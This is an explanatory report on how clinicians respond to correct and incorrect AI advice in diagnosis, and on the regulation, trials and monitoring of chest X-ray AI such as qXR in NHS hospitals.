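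The doctor has to use the patient's history, an examination, blood tests and a chest X-ray to distinguish between pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. If the doctor makes the wrong diagnosis, the patient gets an unnecessary drug and doesn't get the one he needs.

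### Biased models and their heatmaps

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave cases of this kind to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They asked each clinician to judge nine written cases. According to *The Hospitalist*, two came without AI, six with AI predictions for the three diagnoses, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

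Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the score. The other 231 saw the prediction alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

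| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

Clinicians gave three answers per patient, so an 11 percentage point drop in accuracy means about one extra mistake for every three patients. With the heatmaps, the drop was about two points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

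The heatmap showed the flaw in the age-based model about as clearly as a heatmap can, by highlighting the bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs. To benefit, a clinician had to notice this, realise that low bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, and disregard a score she had already seen. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to check. Jabbour told her university that, as well as the explanation itself, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

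Many errors would not be visible in a heatmap. A program can highlight the right patch of lung and still give a high pneumonia score to fluid from heart failure. The heatmap shows which part of the image affected the score, but not whether the program interpreted it correctly.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. The heatmap result in *JAMA* fits this pattern.

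In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, physicians adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, but these results are consistent with physicians taking citations as a sign of accuracy.

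Other explanations add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the important areas raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

These results raise doubts about the FDA's request that developers make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

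### Hiding the doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't recognise a bad prediction, the software could withhold it, an approach called *selective prediction*. Researchers have usually estimated its benefit by combining answers that doctors and software had given separately. For example, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that software which read chest X-rays first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians would do better than either alone. Such estimates assume that knowing the software has withheld a prediction doesn't change how a doctor judges the case.

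In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. They used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure and a model that predicted each of the three diagnoses from the X-ray and the patient's records. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's records to set the reference standard. The model was right on 75% of its 135 predictions.

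The researchers used the correct answers to pick out 28 doubtful predictions by hand, instead of building software to detect them. Only about 10% of these were correct. Every clinician who received AI help saw the other 107 predictions, of which 91% were correct.

Each clinician first judged three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions for six more cases, and 134 to see the same kind of cases with the doubtful predictions hidden. Three of the six cases had at least one doubtful prediction. When the software hid a prediction, the clinician saw the message "the model defers to you" beside that diagnosis, but could usually still see the scores for the patient's other diagnoses.

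The table covers only the 28 doubtful predictions. "Unneeded" is the share of patients without the condition whom clinicians treated or diagnosed, and "missed" is the share of patients with the condition whom they did not treat or diagnose.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
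| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Unneeded diagnosis | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. With the predictions hidden, clinicians' accuracy was 55%, not significantly below the 62% they achieved alone, but missed treatment rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. An earlier version of the paper reported a more complete recovery, with accuracy of 66% for clinicians alone, 56% when they saw the predictions and 64% when the predictions were hidden, though missed diagnoses and treatments also increased in that version.

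The clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose pneumonia, which reduced false positives but led to more missed cases. They also missed more patients who needed treatment, without reducing unnecessary treatment. Untreated pneumonia can kill, so a hospital might reasonably reject fewer false positives in exchange for more missed cases, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

The clinicians all did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain why they missed more later. This seems unlikely, because on the 107 mostly correct predictions, their treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% with selective prediction.

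Selective prediction was the best of the three arrangements overall. Weighted by the number of predictions in each of the two sets, treatment accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the doubtful ones hidden. But the 77% is close to the best that hiding predictions could achieve with this model, because the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose what to hide. Real software would have to rely on a signal such as its own uncertainty, so it would show some bad predictions and hide some good ones.

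Whether suppressing poor AI predictions is worthwhile also depends on whether the AI or the clinicians perform better. Vanderbilt University's *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) reports that suppression improved overall performance when the AI was better than the clinicians. When the clinicians were better, relying on them alone was often at least as fair to different groups of patients.

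### How a missing prediction can reassure

Suppose the software gives a patient a heart-failure score of 85 out of 100 and a COPD score of 20, but defers on pneumonia, giving no score. The doctor already has a good explanation for the breathlessness and no pneumonia score to remind her of that possibility, so she may give pneumonia less thought than she would have without the software. Jabbour and colleagues suggest this as one cause of the missed treatments. Another possible cause is that clinicians took the missing score to mean that the software had found nothing.

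The researchers tried to prevent the second mistake by testing whether clinicians in the selective-prediction group understood deferral. Before continuing, these clinicians had to correctly answer a question establishing that the tool's prediction could be either positive or negative when it deferred, and that they should judge for themselves. A clinician can know this and still be influenced by the missing prediction a few minutes later.

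Reassurance may be slightly too simple an explanation, because clinicians rated the cases as a little harder when the software deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 without AI). They apparently felt less sure of the case as a whole, but were also less likely to treat the condition the software had not scored.

A missing score can be evidence about whether a patient has a disease. Suppose 50 of 100 patients with suspected pneumonia have it, and the software withholds its score when it is uncertain. It might score 40 of the 50 patients with pneumonia and 30 of the 50 without. Only 10 of the 30 patients with no score would then have pneumonia, so a doctor would be right to lower her estimate from 50% to 33%. With different software, she might be right to raise it. A hospital that withholds scores should therefore tell its doctors how often each condition is present when the score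 is missing.

The software could instead hide all of a patient's scores whenever one is doubtful. This would avoid drawing attention to the other scores, but clinicians would lose the help those scores give. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, an earlier study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, used this all-or-nothing design for a simpler task, spotting animals in wildlife photographs. Withholding the AI's answer reduced the harm from its mistakes, but people still behaved differently when they knew the AI had left the decision to them.

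Previous experience may help. Among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a clinical decision support tool at work, missed treatment rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the software deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose only from 35% to 37%, and their accuracy recovered fully, from 52% with the wrong predictions on display to 61% with them hidden. (The less experienced group recovered only from 52% to 55%.)

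This lead is promising but does not yet justify relying on experience. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. They missed more treatments to begin with, so the final rates of 37% and 43% differ less than the changes do. Practice cases with feedback would be an inexpensive way to test whether experience itself makes the difference.

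### Wrong advice with a human label

Doctors also follow bad advice from people. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases.

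Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points higher. The label on the advice made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so these gaps combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice.

The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but this scepticism did not protect them from being misled when the advice was wrong. A hospital therefore can't judge how much its doctors depend on a program by asking whether they trust it. Warning doctors to be sceptical of AI may also change their opinion of its advice more than it changes their diagnoses.

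Doctors usually look at a case before they ask a colleague, whereas software often supplies its answer at the start. Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing the answer first could lead a doctor to look for signs that confirm it, and that showing advice only on request might help, though they didn't test this.

In the same experiment, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were wrong both times they received wrong advice, while 28% and 17% were right both times. Two cases per doctor are too few to show that some doctors are reliably gullible and others reliably critical, because chance would produce a similar split. The radiologists' figures imply that they were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If each result were a coin toss, about 25% of them would have been wrong both times and 25% right both times. For the other physicians, who were right less often,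 chance would give about 39% and 14%. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, but it doesn't show which doctors will be misled next time.

### Summaries instead of recommendations

Software can also organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the doctor. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on simulated cases of injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other clinicians worked through 12 cases. A recording described each patient for about 90 seconds, and participants had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

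Three cases came without AI. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. The remaining six had the same display, and at the end of the recording it also showed risk estimates and a recommendation about each treatment. Three of the 12 recommendations each person was due to receive were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With summaries alone they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the summaries may have had no effect. The difference between recommendations and summaries was not significant in a direct comparison, so the trial does not establish that recommendations are better.

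Wrong recommendations did little visible harm, mainly because they came too late. Participants had already given about four in five of their final answers before the recommendation was due. After a wrong recommendation appeared, they switched to a wrong answer only twice.

Judging by the same timing, part of the apparent advantage of recommendations was probably luck. Final answers given before the recording ended were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with summaries alone, although the screen had shown the same kind of information in both until then. The 64% excludes people who later corrected themselves, but there were only 16 such corrections, and including their original answers lowers the figure to about 61%.

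Earlier recommendations would influence more decisions, but the software would have less information and doctors would have formed less of their own judgement to compare with its advice. Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, twelve said they had ignored them, and some worried about the legal consequences of overruling the software.

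The doctors worried less about the summaries, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". That confidence could be a risk, because a summary can highlight the wrong finding or leave out an important one. Mastrianni and colleagues planted errors only in the recommendations, so their trial didn't test whether doctors would notice a misleading summary.

Hospitals could also make doctors record a decision before they see the software's. Mastrianni and colleagues review experiments showing that this can make people accept less advice, whether right or wrong, and that users find such systems less useful. Hospitals could teach doctors about AI too, but *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which this did not eliminate automation bias when physicians made diagnoses with a language model.

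### Showing examples of the diagnosis

The EEG program ProtoPMed-EEG showed users a known recording that resembled the new one. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried a related idea on chest X-rays in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. They displayed the AI's diagnosis beside four past X-rays for which physicians had confirmed the same diagnosis, so the doctor could compare them with the new image before accepting the AI's answer.

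Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Each physician received each kind of help on three X-rays. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis with four examples | 69% | 27% |

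When the AI was right, accuracy was five points higher with the examples, but each figure in that column has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. This is unsurprising, because all four examples then illustrate the wrong diagnosis. They may help a doctor see that the new X-ray doesn't match, but they don't show what else it could be. Also showing examples of the main alternatives might work better.

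When the AI was wrong, doctors did no worse with it than without it, and Solomon and colleagues infer that they fell back on their own expertise. But the images the AI got wrong were also hard for the doctors, who got only 24% of them right unaided. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether doctors would give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong, because few had a correct answer to begin with.

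The examples seemed most useful to doctors who were unsure. When physicians had low confidence in a diagnosis, they were right about 30% of the time with examples, 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with a heatmap. These groups must have been small, and doctors who were less sure with one kind of help may have been looking at harder X-rays. Examining four more images per case also takes time, which Solomon and colleagues did not measure.

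### From planted errors to real patients

Vignettes are the only practical way to give many doctors the same wrong advice without endangering anyone. They work reasonably well for showing that doctors can be misled, but much less well for predicting how much harm a particular program would do.

Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI mistakes include far more errors than a hospital should tolerate. In the selective-prediction experiment, half of the cases with AI help included a doubtful prediction. These predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, while the other predictions, which were mostly correct, raised it by 5. The program would therefore improve accuracy overall if fewer than about 29% of its predictions were doubtful. At 5%, it would raise accuracy by about 4 points. These estimates assume that doctors would respond to each kind of prediction as they did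 in the experiment, but they might check less carefully if mistakes were rare.

An average gain could also hide a serious problem for one group. In the earlier experiment, the pneumonia model's errors were in patients over 80, so a hospital with few such patients might have good overall results even while they received unnecessary antibiotics.

Planted errors also differ from the errors software makes by itself. Gaube and colleagues attached wrong advice to cases at random, including some that most doctors would probably have diagnosed correctly. Real errors are more likely to occur in difficult cases, where doctors are already less accurate and wrong advice can do less damage. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used complex cases because its model performed poorly on them, and physicians without AI chose the best treatment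 only 47% of the time. Studies that plant errors at random may therefore overstate the harm per mistake. But the selective-prediction experiment used its model's own errors, and clinicians' accuracy still fell by 12 points.

Working conditions could make automation bias stronger or weaker than these results suggest. An editorial published with the *JAMA* study argued that time pressure would probably make it worse, according to AuntMinnieEurope. But unlike someone taking a 20-minute online survey for a $50 gift card, a doctor on a ward is responsible for a real patient and can order another test, ask a colleague or change the treatment the next day.

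Clinicians' trust in a program can also change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes some clinicians who accepted wrong recommendations and others who lost trust in the software after seeing an error, even though it was performing as expected. Clinicians who lose trust this way might avoid the next bad prediction but ignore many good ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures from a well-known mammography experiment directly to practice, because the experiment's simulated system gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images.

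The size of the effect also varies widely between groups. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mainly on their own judgement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice, and found that wrong advice often reduced performance, though experts tended to be less susceptible.

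More realistic experiments are possible. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive care doctors in a simulation suite examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and prescribed treatment at a nurse's request, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. A hospital could go further with software it already uses by withholding the advice for a small, random share of patients. Comparing these patients' diagnoses with other patients' would show how often the advice changed a doctor's mind, and later tests would show how often the change was a mistake.

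## Chest X-ray AI in hospital service

Companies need a regulator's permission before they can sell chest X-ray software to hospitals. Qure.ai's program qXR, which marks suspicious regions on the image, has since undergone much more evaluation than most. NICE has assessed it, and five English hospital groups have tested it in a randomised trial.

### What a device regulator asks for

In the United States, most radiology software reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, meaning roughly that it has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. For AI, the evidence is usually a test on stored images, sometimes with a reader study. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption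 arguments*.

Clearance doesn't show that the software will work as well on a particular hospital's patients, that radiologists will make better decisions with it, or that anyone will be diagnosed sooner. The older product may have gained clearance by comparison with a still older one, so a long chain of products can be approved without anyone measuring a patient outcome.

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from review when the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar device. In return, manufacturers would monitor their software after sale and train its users. The Radiological Society of North America objected that most imaging models have learned only from old records, that prospective trials are scarce, and that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small updates. Imaging Technology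 News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a new kind of product, cleared in September, that is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to a particular task.

The FDA refused the request in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) reported that a final order followed on 17 September. A company therefore can't send hospitals a clinically important update without FDA review, unless the FDA has approved a plan for that change in advance. Hospitals also have to check that the version they run is the one the FDA cleared.

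Some diagnostic software needs no clearance at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that replaced a 2022 version, sets out four conditions that software must meet to escape the device rules:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations and leaves the decision to her.
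- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Chest X-ray AI fails the first condition even if it explains its results well. The FDA has become more lenient about the third condition. Software that gives a single diagnosis instead of a list of options still fails it, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

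According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), the FDA will not ask for clearance of a program that uses a radiologist's own findings to draft a summary with a recommended diagnosis. If the same program also analyses the image, it is a regulated device. Software for urgent decisions generally stays regulated too, because the FDA expects automation bias to increase when users have no time to consider other information. These rules are fairly easy to apply, but the type of input is only a rough guide to the risk, because a wrong diagnosis in a well-written summary could mislead a doctor as easily as a misplaced box on an X-ray.

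In the European Union, most chest X-ray AI needs a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that checks the company's clinical evidence and quality controls. The EU has no equivalent of the 510(k) comparison for this software. qXR is in class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need this outside check as high-risk, so it will add duties on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight to the ordinary device rules, which already apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

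### A model that recognised the hospital

Software that passes a regulator's tests can still perform worse at the next hospital because of *dataset shift*, a difference in patients or equipment between the data used to build a model and the data it later analyses. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), for example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

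Part of the explanation is that about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. The researchers found that a network could tell the two hospitals' images apart almost perfectly, helped by details such as the metal markers that staff place at the edge of the picture. A program that ignored the lungs and labelled only the Mount Sinai X-rays as pneumonia would catch about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection and correctly clear about four in five of the other X-rays, for an AUROC of about 0.86. In Indiana, where there were no Mount Sinai X-rays to recognise, the same program would do no better than chance.

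Adding a second hospital to the training data had therefore made it possible for the model to reach correct answers from differences between the hospitals rather than from signs of disease. The same problem arose during the pandemic, when developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) that models trained this way relied on differences between the sources and did much worse on data from elsewhere.

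Researchers now check where the sick and healthy patients in a dataset came from, and test the software on data from hospitals that weren't used in training. This helps, but a good result at one outside hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. The drop in performance varied widely in the review of deep-learning studies described earlier. A hospital can't know how large its own drop will be until it tries the software on its own X-rays.

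### The same accuracy at 1% and 10%

Even if a program's accuracy doesn't change between hospitals, the meaning of its flags can. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% for some disease. One hospital uses it on patients sent by GPs, of whom 1% have the disease. Another uses it in a specialist clinic, where 10% do. For every 1,000 X-rays, they would see:

| | 1% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
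|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 9 | 90 |
| False alarms | 99 | 90 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has the disease | 8% | 50% |
| Missed cases | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a cleared patient has the disease | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two hospitals have a similar number of false alarms, but the first has 11 for every real case found and the second has one. If both gave every flagged patient a CT scan, which shows the chest in much more detail than an X-ray, the first would do 12 scans for each case found and the second would do two. But a cleared patient is about ten times as likely to have the disease at the second hospital, so software that looks safe for clearing GP patients could be unsafe in the clinic.

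### NICE's assessment

NICE's 2023 assessment of chest X-ray AI for suspected lung cancer covered people referred by their GP, a group with low prevalence of the disease. NICE asked for more research on every product it considered and ruled out core NHS funding for them, as it later did in its draft on EEG software. Hospitals already using one of the products could continue only if they did so as part of a proper evaluation and a clinician also reviewed each X-ray. The assessment's list now has 13 products, including qXR.

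The main gap NICE found was a lack of evidence on whether clinicians were more accurate with the software than without it in people referred by their GP. It warned that the software could lead to missed cancers, or to unnecessary scans that would overburden CT services, and that reading might take longer. It also wanted to know how often the software failed or rejected an image, and whether it worked for people who are hard to X-ray, such as those with scoliosis or severe obesity.

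NICE has since removed one product, Red dot, which is no longer available in the UK, and renumbered the guidance. The last review it listed was in February 2025, and the recommendations were still the same in June 2026.

In June 2023, without waiting for the missing evidence, NHS England announced £21 million for chest AI in 66 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) followed the programme in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. The software was due to be in use by December 2023, but the first trusts started in April 2024, and only 24 of the 66 were using it by that November. Eight of the ten regional networks in the study wanted it to prioritise urgent cases, among other things.

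### LungIMPACT

In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report LungIMPACT, a trial of whether moving X-rays up the queue helps patients. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers randomised days instead of patients. On some days, the AI software qXR alerted staff to X-rays it classified as abnormal, so that they could report these first. On the other days, X-rays stayed in their usual order.

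Staff could see qXR's marks on the images on both kinds of day. The trial therefore tested only the order of the queue, and it can't show whether using AI is better than not using it.

| Median time from X-ray to | Usual order | AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
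| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly, with no significant difference in the stage of the cancers at diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* described a 2024 interim analysis in which patients had a CT scan after 27 days instead of 32, but this advantage disappeared in the full data.

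The result for diagnosis is less precise than Woznitza and colleagues' word "conclusively" suggests. Only 558 people had lung cancer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, so a gain of about a week is still possible. The CT result is more precise. For scans within 14 days, which are the most likely to have resulted from the X-ray, the interval runs from 9% faster to 10% slower, or less than a day either way.

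### Why a faster report did not bring a faster scan

A patient with a suspicious X-ray usually needs a CT scan before doctors can diagnose lung cancer. Suppose a CT department can scan ten of these patients a day, ten new ones arrive each day, and 80 are already waiting, so each new patient waits eight days. If AI brings every X-ray report forward by half a day, patients join the CT queue half a day sooner and the queue grows from 80 to 85. The department still scans ten patients a day, so everyone has their scan on the same day as before.

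A patient would gain the half day if the scanner had free slots, or if the department moved her ahead of other patients, who would then wait longer. But half a day is only about 1% of the 46 days that diagnosis took in the trial.

English hospitals had little spare CT capacity. In April 2025 the median wait was two days for a GP patient's X-ray report and 15 days for a chest CT. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In LungIMPACT, only 172 scans took place on the same day, 88 with AI priority and 84 without.

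*Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, an earlier trial in which specially trained radiographers reported X-rays straight away and could also send patients directly for a same-day CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, a much larger effect than in LungIMPACT, even though radioX used no AI. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

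A hospital that wants faster diagnoses should therefore make CT slots available first. AI might then help choose which patients get them, although every false alarm would use up a slot that someone else needed. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that a person should check each flagged X-ray immediately and, if the finding is real, order the full set of follow-up tests. A trial of whether AI adds anything to such a service would need to offer same-day scans both with and without AI.

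Three months after the trial was published, the UK government announced another £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029. Its press release, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, said that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, "compared to 8 days for the most complex cases previously". The two figures are not comparable, because only the second is limited to the most complex cases. The only benefit LungIMPACT found was faster analysis, and its patients were not diagnosed measurably sooner.

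### Letting software sign off normal X-rays

Software could save radiologists more time by reporting normal X-rays itself, which would also avoid doctors combining its evidence badly with their own. ChestLink, one of the products on NICE's list, can work this way, but it cannot do so for GP patients in England because NICE requires a clinician to review every X-ray.

LungIMPACT didn't test this use. Its records do provide recent evidence, on a large scale, about the cancers that software might miss. The table divides the 558 people with lung cancer by whether qXR and the human report found anything abnormal on the X-ray, with the median time to diagnosis:

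| | qXR: abnormal | qXR: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Human report: abnormal | 450 people, 38 days | 22 people, 50 days |
| Human report: normal | 53 people, 106 days | 33 people, 177 days |

If qXR had signed off every X-ray on which it found nothing, 22 people, or 4% of those with cancer, would not have had the abnormal report that probably led to further tests. Their wait might then have been closer to 177 days than to 50.

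qXR nevertheless rated fewer of the cancer patients' X-rays normal than the human readers did (55 against 86). It would be a mistake to conclude that it was safer. An "abnormal" result could be any of 29 findings, including an enlarged heart, and a program that flags freely will flag more people with cancer. The readers had also seen qXR's marks, so their reports don't show what they would have found alone. And in some of the 33 people whom both missed, the tumour may not have been visible yet.

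A program that replaces the human reader must also detect conditions other than cancer. qXR's findings differed from the human report on at least one point for 30% of the X-rays, and experts reviewed most of these. They confirmed a collapsed lung on 14 X-rays, three of which qXR had missed. They also confirmed nodules (small round spots that may be early cancers) on 1,649 X-rays, and qXR had missed them on 343. Twenty of those 343 X-rays belonged to people later diagnosed with lung cancer. These miss rates are probably higher than the rates for all X-rays, because the review excluded those on which qXR's findings fully matched the reader's.

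A developer can reduce the misses by setting the software to clear an X-ray only when an abnormality is very unlikely, but the software then clears fewer normal X-rays. Plesner and colleagues measured this tradeoff in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), with 1,961 X-rays from four Danish hospitals. At a sensitivity of 98%, the software could clear 53% of the normal X-rays. At 99.9%, it could clear 25% of them. That was only 9% of all the X-rays, because most of these patients had something abnormal. At a hospital with healthier patients, the software would clear a larger share of all X-rays.

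In the Danish study, software set to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' original reports (87%) made critical misses on 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Matching radiologists' sensitivity is therefore not enough, because more of the software's misses can be critical. In both this study and LungIMPACT, a person had reported every X-ray, so neither shows what happens to patients whose X-rays go without a human report.

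### Testing, thresholds and monitoring

Ramsay and colleagues describe how NHS trusts prepared to use the software. Staff first had to connect it to the local image systems and check that X-rays and results arrived correctly. Some trusts then ran it in "shadow mode", in which it processes current X-rays but nobody uses the results in patients' care. Some also let a few experienced users try it before everyone else. Trainers told staff to make their own assessment before looking at the software's.

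Shadow mode is a good time to check for dataset shift and set the threshold, since the hospital can count how many X-rays the software would have flagged at each setting and compare that with the number its staff could check. The hospital may also be able to choose which findings trigger a priority alert. *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer* describes a method for this. The researchers compared how often 19 AI findings appeared in 4,408 X-rays from people with lung cancer and in 107,065 from the general referral population.

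Few people referred for a chest X-ray have lung cancer, so a finding's likelihood ratio is roughly its frequency in people with lung cancer divided by its frequency in all referrals. If the software reports a finding in 40% of people with lung cancer and 5% of all referrals, the ratio is about 8, and the finding would raise a patient's risk from 0.6%, the rate in LungIMPACT, to nearly 5%. A finding with frequencies of 30% and 20% would raise it only to 0.9%, and an alert for it would mostly move people without lung cancer up the queue.

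In LungIMPACT, qXR flagged 458 of the disputed X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the experts confirmed 11. Its specificity for this finding was 98%, but collapsed lungs were so rare among these GP patients that 98% of the flags were false. Readers told the researchers that they could dismiss most false alarms quickly, but they risk getting used to dismissing them.

After installation, the hospital needs to notice if the software starts to perform worse, perhaps because of a new X-ray machine or a software update. NHS England asked trusts for figures from before installation and after 3, 6 and 12 months. Staff found these hard to collect from separate computer systems, and only 8 of the 11 networks had submitted the first set when Ramsay and colleagues checked. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from that of other changes, such as an extra radiologist.

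Missed cancers are especially hard to monitor because there are so few of them. University College London Hospital contributed 10,576 X-rays to LungIMPACT over 17 months, and 0.38% of its patients had lung cancer. That is at most about 40 people, or seven every three months. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%, the software would miss about one more cancer every three months, and that patient might not be diagnosed until months later.

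The share of X-rays that the software flags is much easier to track, and a sudden change would be a reason to investigate. Reviewing disagreements between the software and the human report is also useful. LungIMPACT's experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays with disagreements and found something that needed action on 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, or 24%, but this seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) Most hospitals couldn't review that many, but they could check a random sample.

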